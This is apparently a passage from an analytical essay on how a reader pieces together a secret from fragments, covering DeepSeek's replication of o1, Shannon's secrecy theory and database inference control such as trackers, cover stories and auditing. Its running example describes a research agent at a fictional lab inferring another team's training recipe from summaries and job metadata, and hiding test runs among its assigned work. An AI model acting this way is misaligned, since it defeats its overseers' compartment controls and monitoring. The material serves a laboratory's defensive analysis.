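Two Chinese companies published technical reports on comparable models in January 2025. DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1*, describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, which learned to reason without worked examples. Training rewarded it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format, and its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The finished model, R1, also learned from thousands of prepared examples and went through further rounds of training. It scored 79.8 per cent, compared with 79.2 for the version of o1 that OpenAI released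 in December 2024. Moonshot AI's *Kimi k1.5* reports a score of 77.5 per cent for its model.

Many outsiders had expected something more complicated. OpenAI had published research in 2023 on grading every step of a solution, and tree search, which explores many possible continuations, had worked well in programs that play Go. DeepSeek's researchers tried both and reported that neither succeeded. They found it hard to define a step and to judge automatically whether it was right, and a model trained against an automatic judge learns to exploit the judge's errors. Tree search worked poorly because text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves. The researchers added that these failures do not prove either approach unworkable.

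Moonshot's team also did without step grading and tree search, but presents this more as a choice than as the result of failed trials. It left out a third common component, a value network, which estimates how promising an unfinished answer is. The team reasoned that a value network would penalise a wrong turn even when the model later noticed and corrected it, although practising such corrections is useful.

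Nobody outside OpenAI can say how close these methods are to o1's, because OpenAI has not published its methods and very different ones can produce similar scores. The best evidence comes from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, who wrote on 28 January 2025 that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. He did not say which ones, but he confirmed to other laboratories that DeepSeek's public report contained part of OpenAI's secret, which is the kind of confirmation the government had refused to give in *Halkin*.

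A day later the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had seen some evidence of distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and suspected DeepSeek. OpenAI did not publish the evidence with the accusation. When *Nature* published a revised version of DeepSeek's report in September 2025, the researchers denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that web pages in their base model's training data included many answers generated by those models, so some indirect benefit is possible.

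Hiding o1's full reasoning made the model harder to copy but did not prevent copying. The second part of *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reported that a model trained on tens of thousands of examples distilled from o1 through its public interface beat the preview version of o1 on the AIME. R1-Zero is the strongest evidence that DeepSeek had more than a copy, because its reasoning training included no examples to imitate. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said he could not be certain that R1 had used no OpenAI examples, but thought other laboratories' replications showed that the training method didn't need them. That seems right. Distillation may have improved DeepSeek's model, but it does not explain how DeepSeek got a training method that others could repeat. Distillation also differs from mosaic inference, since a company can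 distil a model's behaviour without understanding how its owner produced it.

### Which hints did the work

All these outsiders knew that there was something to find, which matters most when attempts fail. A team that tries tree search without success might reasonably conclude that models cannot learn to reason this way, and use its computing power elsewhere. If the team has seen o1's scores, though, it knows that some version works and has a reason to try the next one. The Livermore physicists had the same advantage over their wartime predecessors, who did not know whether a bomb was possible.

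Researchers can know that a result is possible without knowing how to get it. After September 2024 researchers knew that o1 worked, but capable ones still spent months on step grading and tree search. Knowing that the general method was reinforcement learning helped them rule out many alternatives, as Alchian's list of metals did for him, but reinforcement learning is a much larger field to search than four or five metals.

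Measurable outputs probably helped the AI teams more than the name did. DeepSeek could run each new version of its model on the same public competition problems as o1 and see at once how far behind it was. It could then find a good method by trial and error, without deducing OpenAI's choices one by one. Morland had no such test, and the Livermore team had one only because weapons designers did the calculations for it. Frank told his audiences that understanding is much harder to transfer than a few pages of facts. Quick, cheap tests are one way to acquire that understanding without a teacher, but they are cheap only for a team that already has the chips and engineers.

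It is still unclear how much OpenAI's hints helped DeepSeek. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm that it later used for R1. It released a preview of R1 only ten weeks after the o1 announcement. DeepSeek may have learned from OpenAI's post mainly where to concentrate its effort, or it may have got there anyway, a little later. The rerun test would settle this for an agent, but nobody can repeat DeepSeek's work without the o1 announcement.

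An agent inside FrontierOrg starts with more information than any of these outsiders had. It can learn from ALPINE's summary that the recipe works, and the summary includes measured outputs from the secret method, which are much more specific than OpenAI's graphs. The agent may lack access to the computing power needed to test its guesses, and a laboratory can control that access more easily than it can control what the agent knows.

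These cases don't show how often such attempts succeed, because failures are less likely to be reported. Alchian told his story for the rest of his life, but if he had chosen the wrong metal, RAND would have had no reason to suppress his memorandum and he would have had little reason to mention it. DeepSeek described its failed approaches in a report on a model that worked, while companies that tried to match o1 and gave up had nothing to announce. Some successes also go unreported, because a company or intelligence service that works out a rival's secret usually keeps quiet about it.

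Livermore's experiment suffers least from this problem, because the laboratory committed to the attempt before anyone knew the outcome. But it was a single attempt by an unusually able team, and its result is still in dispute. To estimate a success rate, researchers would need to run many attempts at secrets the examiners already know and count every failure. That was hardly practical when each attempt took physicists three years, but researchers can do it with language models.

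## How much a set of fragments gives away

Alchian had only a handful of metals to choose between, while the Livermore physicists and DeepSeek's researchers had far more possibilities. In every case, a useful fragment either rules out some possibilities or changes how likely the rest are. The mathematician Claude Shannon built a theory of ciphers on this idea in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), and much of it applies equally well to a training recipe.

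### Candidates and odds

Shannon describes an eavesdropper's knowledge as a list of candidate messages with a probability attached to each. The probabilities before the eavesdropper intercepts anything are the prior, and those afterwards are the posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two:

posterior probability of a candidate = prior probability × (chance of this fragment if the candidate is true ÷ overall chance of this fragment)

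Suppose SUMMIT's agent starts with a 20 per cent chance that ALPINE's recipe weights examples by difficulty. (All the figures about FrontierOrg here are invented.) The summary then reports a large saving on mixed texts and almost none on uniform ones. The agent would expect that pattern nine times in ten if the recipe weights by difficulty and one time in ten if it doesn't, so the probability rises to 69 per cent. A team that weights by difficulty is, say, six times as likely as one that doesn't to request storage for recording prediction errors, so that request raises the probability to 93 per cent.

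Entropy measures the remaining uncertainty as a single number. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and a list of N equally likely candidates has log₂ N bits, so removing one bit halves the list. When the candidates are not equally likely, entropy is the average of log₂(1/p), where p is each candidate's probability. The mutual information between a secret and a fragment is how much the fragment lowers the secret's entropy on average.

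Shannon proved that further interceptions never increase an eavesdropper's average uncertainty about the key, but a particular fragment can make a reader less certain for a while. The agent's uncertainty about difficulty weighting starts at 0.72 bits and rises to 0.89 after the summary, because the agent was fairly sure that the answer was no and is now undecided. The storage request then lowers the uncertainty to 0.36 bits.

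He worked through a small case, a cipher that shifts every letter along the alphabet by the same distance, which leaves 26 candidates. After three letters, only four decipherments had a substantial probability, and the right one had 11 per cent. After four letters, two were left, and the wrong one was more probable, at 63 per cent to 37. The fifth letter identified the right one. Anyone who had tested the eavesdropper after the fourth letter would probably have got a wrong answer and thought the message safe. A laboratory that tests an agent on today's fragments can likewise conclude that a secret is safe when one more fragment could reveal it.

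### Perfect secrecy

In Shannon's definition, a system has perfect secrecy if intercepting a cryptogram never changes the probabilities an eavesdropper should assign to the possible messages. This requires each cryptogram to have the same probability whatever the message is. A cipher can achieve this, but it needs at least as many keys as there are possible messages.

ALPINE's summary would keep the recipe perfectly secret if the same wording were equally likely whichever recipe the team had used. This is possible for some details. The summary would reveal nothing about the schedule, for example, if every candidate schedule responded to the data in the same way. But Dr. Chen wants to know how this particular recipe behaves, which usually depends on its design, so a summary equally likely under every design would be of no use to her.

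*Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) shows how hard it is to write anything substantial that doesn't depend on a secret the writer knows. Holtzman and West gave language models a secret word, told them not to reveal or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A reader, usually the same model, then saw two stories and had to pick the one whose writer had been given a particular word. No story contained its secret word, yet for Claude Opus 4.6 the reader was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the models wrote short jokes instead, the reader did no better than chance. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words, which came close to perfect secrecy because the joke ignored the word altogether.

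Telling the models to avoid anything associated with the word did not solve the problem. Most of them avoided it so strongly that the reader picked the wrong story more often than the right one. With GPT-5.4 the reader was right 9 per cent of the time, so a person who reversed the reader's choices would have been right 91 per cent of the time. The secrets were single words and the texts were fiction, so these rates don't carry over to technical summaries. The mechanism probably does, since a researcher who steers a summary away from a topic is still letting the secret shape it.

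### Fifteen bits

Suppose ALPINE's recipe consists of five design choices with eight equally likely options each. There are then 8⁵, or 32,768, possible recipes, so identifying the right one takes 15 bits of information. The agent in SUMMIT first uses the published literature, then the summary, then the storage request, which is metadata about ALPINE's computing jobs.

| Options left after | Measure of difficulty | Use of difficulty | Pace | Learning rate | Batch size | Candidates | Bits left |
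|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 32,768 | 15 |
| Public literature | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1,024 | 10 |
| Sanitised summary | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 128 | 7 |
| Job metadata | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 32 | 5 |

The literature removes 5 bits of uncertainty, the summary 3 and the metadata 2. An agent that tried the remaining 32 candidates one at a time would need about 16 tests on average.

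Fifteen bits is less than two characters of ordinary computer text, so even a passing remark could carry that much. The bits only pick out one recipe from a list that the reader can already write down and implement. They don't include the recipe's code, so they would be worthless to a reader who couldn't implement any of the recipes.

The agent's list of candidates also has to include the right answer. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, so a candidate with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the fragments are. If ALPINE had invented something nobody outside had thought of, the agent could narrow its list to a single recipe and still be wrong, though it might notice that no candidate fitted well and start looking elsewhere. A new idea is therefore somewhat better protected than a new combination of old ideas.

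Real options are not equally likely either. Alvim, Mardziel and Hicks (2017) note that many people choose passwords by some strategy, and that an analysis that ignores these strategies can underestimate how easily an attacker will guess the passwords. Engineers habitually start from published defaults, prefer round numbers and reuse what worked in their last project, so an agent that has seen plenty of FrontierOrg's code would begin with fewer than 15 bits of uncertainty.

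A count of bits can also fail to show how likely the next guess is to be right, which is what a laboratory cares about most. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) describes two programs that leak about the same mutual information, although an attacker who sees the output is much more likely to guess the secret from one than from the other. Similarly, if the recipe has 32 equally likely candidates, the uncertainty is 5 bits and the first guess succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. If instead one candidate has a probability of one half and 256 others share the rest equally, the uncertainty is still exactly 5 bits, but the first guess succeeds half the time. The average number of tests is higher in the second case, about 65, because a wrong first guess leaves 256 candidates. A laboratory that would suffer badly from one correct guess should look at the probability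 of the most likely candidate as well as the entropy.

The subtraction in the table also assumes that each source removes the same number of bits whatever the agent has already read, which is often untrue. If the summary ruled out only options that the literature had already ruled out, it would add nothing, and the agent would finish with 256 candidates instead of 32. This overlap is called redundancy. Much of what people write about a method repeats what others have written, so adding up the fragments one by one will often overstate the danger. But fragments can also reveal far more together than the sum of what they reveal separately, which is called synergy. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, set out to measure redundancy and synergy separately, because the most widely used earlier measure combined them and could be negative.

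### Fragments that reveal nothing alone

Synergy can be total, meaning that fragments give away nothing separately but the whole secret together. The 32 remaining recipes can be written as strings of five zeros and ones. If ALPINE's is 10110 and five coin tosses give 01101, the exclusive-or of the two strings is 11011, with a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they agree.

A reader who has only 01101 learns nothing about the recipe, because that string is a record of coin tosses. A reader who has only 11011 also learns nothing, because each of the 32 recipes would have produced it with exactly one sequence of tosses, and all the sequences were equally likely. A reader who has both strings can apply exclusive-or again to get the recipe, 10110. Each string alone therefore carries zero bits about the recipe, while the pair carries all five. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) uses the exclusive-or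 of two binary variables as its example of synergy. Shannon's perfectly secret cipher uses the same method, with a random key as long as the message.

FrontierOrg is unlikely to split a secret this way by accident, but ordinary record-keeping can come close. Suppose ALPINE's engineers try all 32 recipes and give each run a random label. A shared spreadsheet lists the labels with their settings. The scheduling system, which everyone can see, shows that run K7 has moved to the company's largest cluster. The spreadsheet doesn't show which recipe won, and the label K7 doesn't reveal the run's settings, but anyone who sees both records can identify the winning recipe.

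A reviewer who judges each item separately would clear both the spreadsheet and the schedule, correctly by that standard, even though together they reveal the whole secret. Reviewing every pair in a thousand documents would mean checking 499,500 pairs, and would still miss a secret split between three documents so that no two of them reveal anything. There are more than 166 million sets of three. An agent doesn't need to try every combination, because it can connect documents that share a label such as K7. Reviewers could search for shared labels too, if the need-to-know rule let them see both documents.

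### What the reader already knows

All these calculations require knowing what the reader already knew. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not have learned without it. Dwork and Naor prove in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (2010) that no useful database can meet this standard in general, because of what its readers may already know.

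They explain the result with a parable. Suppose a woman's exact height is sensitive, and a database reveals only the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone already knows that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact alone reveals little about her height, but combined with the published average it gives her exact height, even if she isn't in the database.

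The proof builds on the parable by showing how to construct a damaging piece of outside knowledge. A useful release must contain something that its readers could not have predicted. Someone who knows the data can extract an almost random string from those unpredictable answers, combine it with a sensitive fact by exclusive-or, and give the result to an adversary. The adversary can do nothing with it until the release, then works out the same string from the published answers and uses it to recover the fact. Adding noise to the answers doesn't prevent this as long as they stay reasonably accurate, because the construction can tolerate errors. The attack also needs little computing power, provided that someone with the data can find the sensitive fact easily.

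Dwork and Naor concede that this adversary is "arguably contrived", and in practice nobody would have a masked copy of ALPINE's recipe. The theorem rules out a guarantee against every possible reader, and most readers are less well prepared. But a milder version of the problem can easily occur. Suppose an engineer remarks in a chat that ALPINE introduces difficult texts twice as fast as a particular well-known method. An agent trained on the literature already knows that method's pace and can work out ALPINE's exactly, while a person who has never read about the method learns almost nothing.

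Encryption avoids this problem because the recipient has a key that the eavesdropper lacks. Dwork and Naor point out that a database has no such key, because the user and the adversary are the same party. The same is true of SUMMIT's agent, which needs to understand the summary to plan the dataset and can use anything it understands to guess the recipe.

Their alternative is a relative promise called differential privacy. The database adds randomness to its answers so that including or excluding one person's data changes the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a small number that the designers choose. For a group of c people the factor grows to e^(εc), so the protection is weaker. This is deliberate, because such a database is meant to reveal facts about large groups while hiding individuals. ALPINE needs nearly the reverse, because its secret is the general pattern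 of how the recipe behaves across all the data. The method would protect any single text in the training set but reveal the recipe. The relative standard behind the method still suits FrontierOrg, which could apply it by rerunning the agent without the summary.

### What a cleverer reader changes

An agent's background knowledge changes how much information a fragment carries, because a well-read agent starts with better odds of guessing the secret than a poorly read one. Shannon's measures assume a reader who immediately draws every valid conclusion from a fragment, so the mutual information is the same for two agents with the same background knowledge, even if one reasons far better.

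A better reasoner extracts more information from the same set of fragments. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Shannon's terms, the messages carry a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are noise to everyone else.

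Their definition starts from the set of prediction methods that a particular reader can actually carry out, which they write as V. Take the best method in V for predicting the secret without the fragment, and measure its error as the average of log(1/p), where p is the probability that it gave to the true answer. Then do the same for the best method that uses the fragment. The usable information is the difference:

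I_V(fragment → secret) = H_V(secret) − H_V(secret | fragment)

If V contains every possible method, this is Shannon's mutual information, and processing a message can never add information about anything else. With a smaller V, processing can increase the usable information, as when decrypting a message makes it more useful to a human reader. An agent's notes can therefore be more dangerous to FrontierOrg than the fragments it read, even when the notes add no new facts. A weaker agent that could not have connected the summary to the storage request can use a note that connects them, so inferences can build up as agents pass notes along a chain.

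Thinking for longer can have a similar effect. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games better than any human from the rules alone. The rules and the learning method are both simple to describe, so the classical measures miss almost all of what the program learned. An agent that works on the same three fragments for a week may likewise have a much better idea of ALPINE's recipe than it had after an hour.

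A stronger agent does not always gain more from a fragment. Xu and colleagues prove that adding methods to V never increases the uncertainty that remains after reading, but it can also reduce the uncertainty beforehand. A strong agent may have already guessed so much from the literature that the summary adds little. This small gain should not reassure FrontierOrg, because its protection depends on how much uncertainty is left at the end, however the agent got there.

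Holtzman and West's stories show how much the reader matters in practice. DeepSeek V3.2 matched its own stories to the secret words 78 per cent of the time, while Opus matched them 87 per cent of the time. But Opus did slightly worse on Llama 4's and Sonnet 4.6's stories than those models did themselves. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that the usable information in a single item can be negative for a limited reader, when a model would have predicted better by ignoring the item. A storage request unrelated to training could mislead an agent in this way, and decoys are designed to do so.

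### Guesses that an agent can check

Shannon distinguished whether a cipher has a unique solution from how much work it takes to find that solution. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, or 88 bits. He calculated that a machine trying one key every microsecond would need around three trillion years. Yet such ciphers are easy to solve by hand, because a codebreaker can guess one letter and check whether the rest still makes sense. If every check halved the list of keys, 88 checks would be enough.

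Research agents can check their guesses too, by training a small model with a candidate recipe and measuring the saving. Once the fragments have narrowed the list, the protection that remains is at most:

number of remaining candidates × cost of one test

If a test costs $2,000, trying all 32,768 original recipes would cost about $66 million, and trying the last 32 would cost $64,000. The average cost would be about half as much, since the agent can stop when it finds the right one. If the saving appears only in very large runs that cost $5 million each, trying the last 32 would still cost $160 million. Any false candidates that the agent could not dismiss without a test would increase the total.

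The product is an upper limit because the agent may be able to test the five choices separately, as a codebreaker tests single letters. It would then need at most 8 tests for each choice, 40 in all, and could find the recipe for $80,000 without any help from the literature, the summary or the metadata. With their help it would need 10 tests and $20,000, so the fragments would save it $60,000, not the $66 million suggested by the full count of candidates. A recipe whose parts work only in combination is much harder to find by experiment than one whose parts work independently, because a nearly correct guess shows no improvement that could guide the next one. Shannon advised cipher designers to aim for this by making each small piece of the message depend on a large part of the key. ALPINE's engineers will choose whatever trains the best model, but FrontierOrg can consider whether a recipe's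 parts work independently when it decides which recipes to keep in the strictest compartments.

The agent's search is easier than a codebreaker's for two reasons. First, the agent can check its guesses against the summary's measurements, since a candidate that reproduces them in small runs is probably close to ALPINE's recipe. Second, the agent doesn't need ALPINE's exact recipe. If any of 3 recipes among the 32 would do, the average number of tests falls from about 16 to about 8. But small runs are noisy and don't always predict full-scale results, so the agent may need to repeat tests or may settle on the wrong recipe.

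Shannon considered a cipher good enough if the information would be obsolete by the time anyone solved it. The same standard suits algorithmic insights, many of which become obsolete quickly. FrontierOrg could try to meet it by limiting the computing power available to SUMMIT's agent. But the agent's job is to choose training data, and it has to train small models on different mixtures of easy and difficult texts to do that well. Some of those runs would also test its guesses about ALPINE, and in the logs they would look like the work Dr. Chen had asked for.

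## Inference control in multilevel secure databases

If FrontierOrg cannot stop SUMMIT's agent from testing its guesses, it can still try to control the answers the agent receives. Database designers have worked on this problem since the 1970s under the name inference control, which means stopping a user from deducing protected data from answers the user is allowed to have. They found no general solution, even though their problem was easier than FrontierOrg's because their data was in structured tables and their users were people.

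### One store, several clearances

A multilevel database stores data of different sensitivity together and shows each user only what their clearance permits. For example, FrontierOrg might keep one table of its computing jobs, where every employee can see a job's name and size but only ALPINE's staff can see its settings. Each item has a label, here LOW or HIGH, and the software compares the label with the user's clearance before returning the item.

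Thuraisingham writes in *Data Mining, National Security, Privacy and Civil Liberties* that most research on inference control in the early 1970s concerned statistical databases, such as those of census bureaus, and that the US Department of Defense later started a programme on multilevel databases. Su and Ozsoyoglu (1991) trace the work on multilevel relational databases to a 1982 summer study at Woods Hole.

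Denning and Denning, in *Data Security*, list inference controls separately from access controls, which regulate who may read what, and flow controls, which regulate where values may go. The separation matters because inference can succeed even when the other controls work. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, in *NCSC Technical Report* (1996), a survey for the US National Computer Security Center, point out that a user can infer a HIGH fact from LOW data alone, even if nobody ever stored that fact in the database. Inference also depends on what the user has already learned, and Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, in *Secure Databases* (1979), complained that even the newer access controls of their day, which recorded where information came from, kept no history of what the system had already given out.

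### Trackers

A statistical database answers questions about groups and keeps individual records secret. An obvious safeguard is to refuse any question about a very small group. Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker* (1979), showed how easily a questioner can get around it. Their example is a table of twelve people at an imaginary university, of whom five are women:

| Name | Department | Position | Salary |
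|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 |
| Dodd | Computer science | Professor | $15,000 |
| Flynn | Statistics | Professor | $22,000 |
| Irons | Computer science | Student | $3,000 |
| Knapp | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 |

The database holds records on twelve people. It refuses questions about fewer than two of them, and also about more than ten, because a questioner could subtract the answer from the total for all twelve. Someone who knows that Dodd is the only female professor of computer science therefore can't ask for her salary directly. But they can ask for the total salary of all five women, which is $90,000, and of the four women who aren't professors of computer science, which is $75,000. The difference of $15,000 is Dodd's salary.

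The group of four is an individual tracker, and it works only against Dodd. A general tracker works against everybody. If the database refuses groups smaller than k or larger than n − k, where n is the number of records, any group T with between 2k and n − 2k members is a general tracker. The seven men qualify here. For any group C that is too small for the database to discuss, the questioner can calculate:

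total for C = total for (C or T) + total for (C or not T) − total for everyone

The formula works because the two overlapping groups together include everyone once and the members of C a second time. In Dodd's case, the men and Dodd earn a total of $119,000, and the women earn $90,000. Subtracting everyone's total of $194,000 from the sum leaves $15,000, as before. A second formula uses the same tracker to recover the totals for groups that are too large.

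Raising the minimum group size, k, doesn't help much. General trackers can exist until k exceeds a quarter of the records, and double trackers, which use a pair of groups together, can work until k exceeds a third. With k at four, the database would answer queries only about groups of between four and eight people out of twelve, and Denning and colleagues could still work out that Dodd had made a political contribution of $50. They concluded that severe limits may make a database useless for statistics without making it secure. Trackers are also easy to find. Denning and colleagues cite a result by Jan Schlörer that, if all values of each characteristic are equally common, often more than 99 per cent of the possible groups are general trackers.

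ALPINE would have the same problem if it let other teams ask for average results over any ten or more of its training runs. An agent could ask about all the runs in May, then about all the runs in May except those on the largest cluster. If only one run used that cluster, the agent could work out its result by subtraction. It might do this without trying to learn ALPINE's secrets, because comparing overlapping groups is a normal way to analyse data.

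Denning and colleagues suggest changing the data or the answers by unknown amounts, answering from random samples, or fixing the groups in advance so the questioner cannot choose them. Random changes became the basis of differential privacy, which would not protect ALPINE's recipe. Fixed groups suit ALPINE better. It could publish one table of results in groups it chose and refuse to regroup them, but then Dr. Chen could not ask follow-up questions.

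### When rank reveals salary

Some attacks need no arithmetic. Suppose everyone at FrontierOrg can look up a colleague's rank, but only the payroll staff can look up salaries.

| Name | Rank (LOW) | Salary (HIGH) |
|---|---|---|
| Ortiz | Engineer 2 | $180,000 |
| Patel | Engineer 2 | $180,000 |
| Quinn | Engineer 3 | $230,000 |

Ortiz knows her own salary, knows that Patel has the same rank, and knows that the company pays strictly by rank, so she also knows Patel's salary. Database designers call this pay rule a functional dependency. Salary depends functionally on rank if all rows with the same rank have the same salary.

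Su and Ozsoyoglu fix this by making the labels consistent with the dependencies, which here means labelling rank HIGH, like salary. But many people need to know their colleagues' ranks, and a large database has many overlapping dependencies. Ashby and colleagues report Su's proof that it is NP-complete to find the labelling that closes these routes while hiding as little as possible, so no known method is fast for every large database. The designer can also miss a dependency that holds for only some of the rows. *Inference Detection in Database Systems* gives the example of a job title that determines salary in the lower ranks but not in general, which nobody would discover from the table's definition alone.

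Records of AI training contain many dependencies. If a job's chips, running time and efficiency are all LOW, the computing power it used is in effect LOW too. Ashby and colleagues describe work by Hale, Threet and Shenoi on imprecise dependencies, such as a rule that engineers start on a salary of about $40,000. Published advice on how the learning rate should change with the batch size is also an imprecise dependency, so an agent that learns ALPINE's batch size can roughly estimate its learning rate. To protect its learning rate, ALPINE would have to hide the batch size and anything else from which an agent could estimate it, since classifying a rule that is already published would not help.

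Software can find some of these routes. DISSECT, a prototype from the research institute SRI International, searched a database's design for two paths between the same pieces of data, one labelled HIGH and one running entirely through LOW tables. It might have found the link that run K7's label created between ALPINE's settings spreadsheet and the public schedule. But someone would first have had to describe both to DISSECT as parts of one database, and companies rarely keep such a description of their scattered files.

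### Cover stories

A multilevel database can also reveal a secret by rejecting a user's entry. Suppose ALPINE has entered a HIGH job named K7, and an employee with a LOW clearance tries to enter another job with the same name. If the database rejects the name as already taken, the employee learns that a hidden job exists. If it replaces the old entry with the new one, ALPINE loses its record. Ashby and colleagues describe polyinstantiation, a solution that Dorothy Denning and others proposed in 1987. The database keeps both rows and treats each row's label as part of its name.

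| Job | Purpose | Chips | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| K7 | Full-scale test of the recipe | 20,000 | HIGH |
| K7 | Hardware check | 20,000 | LOW |

ALPINE can itself write the LOW row as a cover story, using the same mechanism. An employee who asks about K7 then gets an ordinary answer instead of a refusal that would raise suspicion. Researchers at SRI hoped that software would eventually write such stories automatically.

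The cover story has to agree with everything else the employee can see. If K7 occupies 20,000 chips for three weeks, an employee who knows little about clusters might accept that it is a hardware check, but an agent that has read thousands of job records would probably notice that no other check took so long. The story can also mislead colleagues who are no threat to the secret. If the cluster's managers believe K7 is a hardware check, they may cancel it to make room for something more urgent.

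### Refusing and lying

In controlled query evaluation, the system checks each question against a list of secrets and the answers the user has already received before it replies. If the true answer would reveal a secret, the system can refuse or give a false answer, which researchers call lying.

Refusing to answer is safe only if the system, like the government in *Halkin*, also refuses when it has nothing to hide. Suppose an agent asks whether ALPINE's recipe weights texts by difficulty, and the secret is that it does. If the agent knows that the system would have answered had the recipe not done this, it can infer the secret from the refusal.

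| What the recipe does | Refuse only to protect the secret | Refuse in either case | Lie to protect the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights by difficulty | Refusal | Refusal | "No" |
| Does not | "No" | Refusal | "No" |

A system that refuses only to protect the secret would have answered "no" for any recipe that ignored difficulty, so an agent that knows the policy can read a refusal as "yes". George Sicherman, Wiebren de Jonge and Reind van de Riet analysed this danger in *Answering Queries Without Revealing Secrets* (1983). They found that some refusal rules are safe only while the user doesn't know which facts are secret, and proved that a stricter rule is safe even if the user knows.

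*Foundations of Secure Deductive Databases* (1995), by Piero Bonatti, Sarit Kraus and V. S. Subrahmanian, develops the alternative of letting the system lie. The user then has no refusals to interpret, but the system has to keep its lies consistent. Suppose ALPINE has two secrets, that the recipe weights texts by difficulty and that it raises the difficulty over time. An agent asks whether at least one of these is true, and the system truthfully answers "yes", which reveals neither secret. The agent then asks about the weighting, and the system falsely answers "no". When the agent asks about raising the difficulty, "yes" reveals a secret and "no" contradicts the earlier answers. The system could have avoided this only by lying in answer to the first question too. A system with ten secrets must therefore be ready to deny that any of the ten is true, and the user may end up with a thoroughly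 false picture.

Joachim Biskup compared refusing with lying in 2000 and concluded that refusing is better when users don't know what is secret. He and Bonatti later combined the two approaches. Their system lies when only the true answer would reveal a secret, and refuses when the true answer and its opposite would each reveal one. In the example, it could truthfully answer the first question but would have to refuse the other two. A "yes" to either would reveal a secret directly, and a "no" would reveal the other secret, because the agent already knows that at least one of the two statements is true.

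For a laboratory, I think refusing is clearly better than lying, because Dr. Chen plans her data collection from ALPINE's answers. If ALPINE refuses, she knows that she is missing something and can ask her manager for help, but if it lies, she may spend months collecting the wrong texts.

### Simulatable auditing

The same danger arises with numbers. In this field, an auditor is software that records past answers and refuses a new one if, combined with them, it would reveal a protected value. Suppose ALPINE wants to hide how much each of three training runs saved. An agent asks for the largest saving among the three and learns that it was 30 per cent. It then asks for the largest saving among runs 1 and 2.

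If that answer is also 30 per cent, the auditor can give it safely, because the agent can't tell which of the two runs achieved it. If the answer is lower, run 3 must have saved 30 per cent, so the auditor refuses. But the auditor refuses only in that case, so the agent learns run 3's result from the refusal.

Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim proposed a fix in *Simulatable Auditing* (2005). Their auditor uses only the new question, the earlier questions and the answers already given to decide whether to refuse. The user has the same information and could predict the decision, so a refusal reveals nothing new. In ALPINE's case, the auditor would refuse the second question whatever the real results were, because answering it would be dangerous under some possible results. The drawback is that it also refuses when the true answer would have been harmless.

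Such an auditor would help FrontierOrg, where the need-to-know rule stops any one reviewer from seeing both ALPINE's secret and what SUMMIT has read. A simulatable decision doesn't depend on the secret, so a reviewer in SUMMIT could decide which questions to send to ALPINE without learning the recipe. The reviewer would still need a list of protected topics. A list drawn up for ALPINE's recipe would itself be a clue, so the list would have to cover the design choices that any training recipe involves. A list that broad would probably rule out some of Dr. Chen's questions.

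### The Chinese Wall

David Brewer and Michael Nash based their 1989 Chinese Wall model on a rule from financial consulting. An analyst may start with any client's confidential files, but after opening one oil company's files, can no longer open a competitor's. A bank's files remain available because the bank doesn't compete with either company. Access therefore depends on what the analyst has already seen. The model also restricts writing, since the analyst could otherwise copy the oil company's secrets into the bank's files, where a colleague who advises the competitor might read them.

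FrontierOrg could apply the rule to its agents by letting each session open ALPINE's files or SUMMIT's, but not both. This is easier with agents than with people because an analyst can't forget what they've learned about a client, whereas a company can end one session and start another that has read nothing, provided that it hasn't trained the model on the files or given the sessions a shared memory.

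A wall between the two compartments would not stop inference from the summary, because Brewer and Nash allow sanitised information to cross. FrontierOrg could instead place the wall between fragments, so that a session that has read ALPINE's summary can't read its job metadata. In the earlier example with 32,768 possible recipes, this would leave the agent with 128 candidates to search instead of 32. But someone has to recognise that the two items are dangerous together, and anyone who reads a rule forbidding the combination learns that they are related.

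### Where the theory stopped

Thuraisingham writes that she showed in 1990 that the general inference problem is unsolvable, meaning that no single procedure can give the right answer in every case. Ashby and colleagues report a related observation by Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer that, for most systems of reasoning, a program can confirm that a deduction is possible by finding it, but may run forever if none exists.

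Despite these results, a laboratory can still check a particular case. FrontierOrg could go through all 32,768 recipes in the example and see which ones a given summary rules out. The greater difficulty is that nobody can write down everything the reader knows. Many researchers assumed that users reason only from what is in the database, which they called a closed-world assumption. Ashby and colleagues list eleven kinds of information that people use to make inferences, and the assumption leaves out four of them: unrecorded meanings of the data, specialist knowledge of the field, common knowledge and common sense.

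Donald Marks tried to avoid this problem by ignoring the user's reasoning and comparing only its start and end. If the database contains two projects with the same LOW data but different HIGH data, no valid reasoning can derive the HIGH data from the LOW data with certainty, whatever else the user knows. FrontierOrg could look for an old project whose summary resembled ALPINE's but whose recipe was different. Finding one would show that the recipe can't be deduced with certainty from the summary, but an agent could still make a very good guess.

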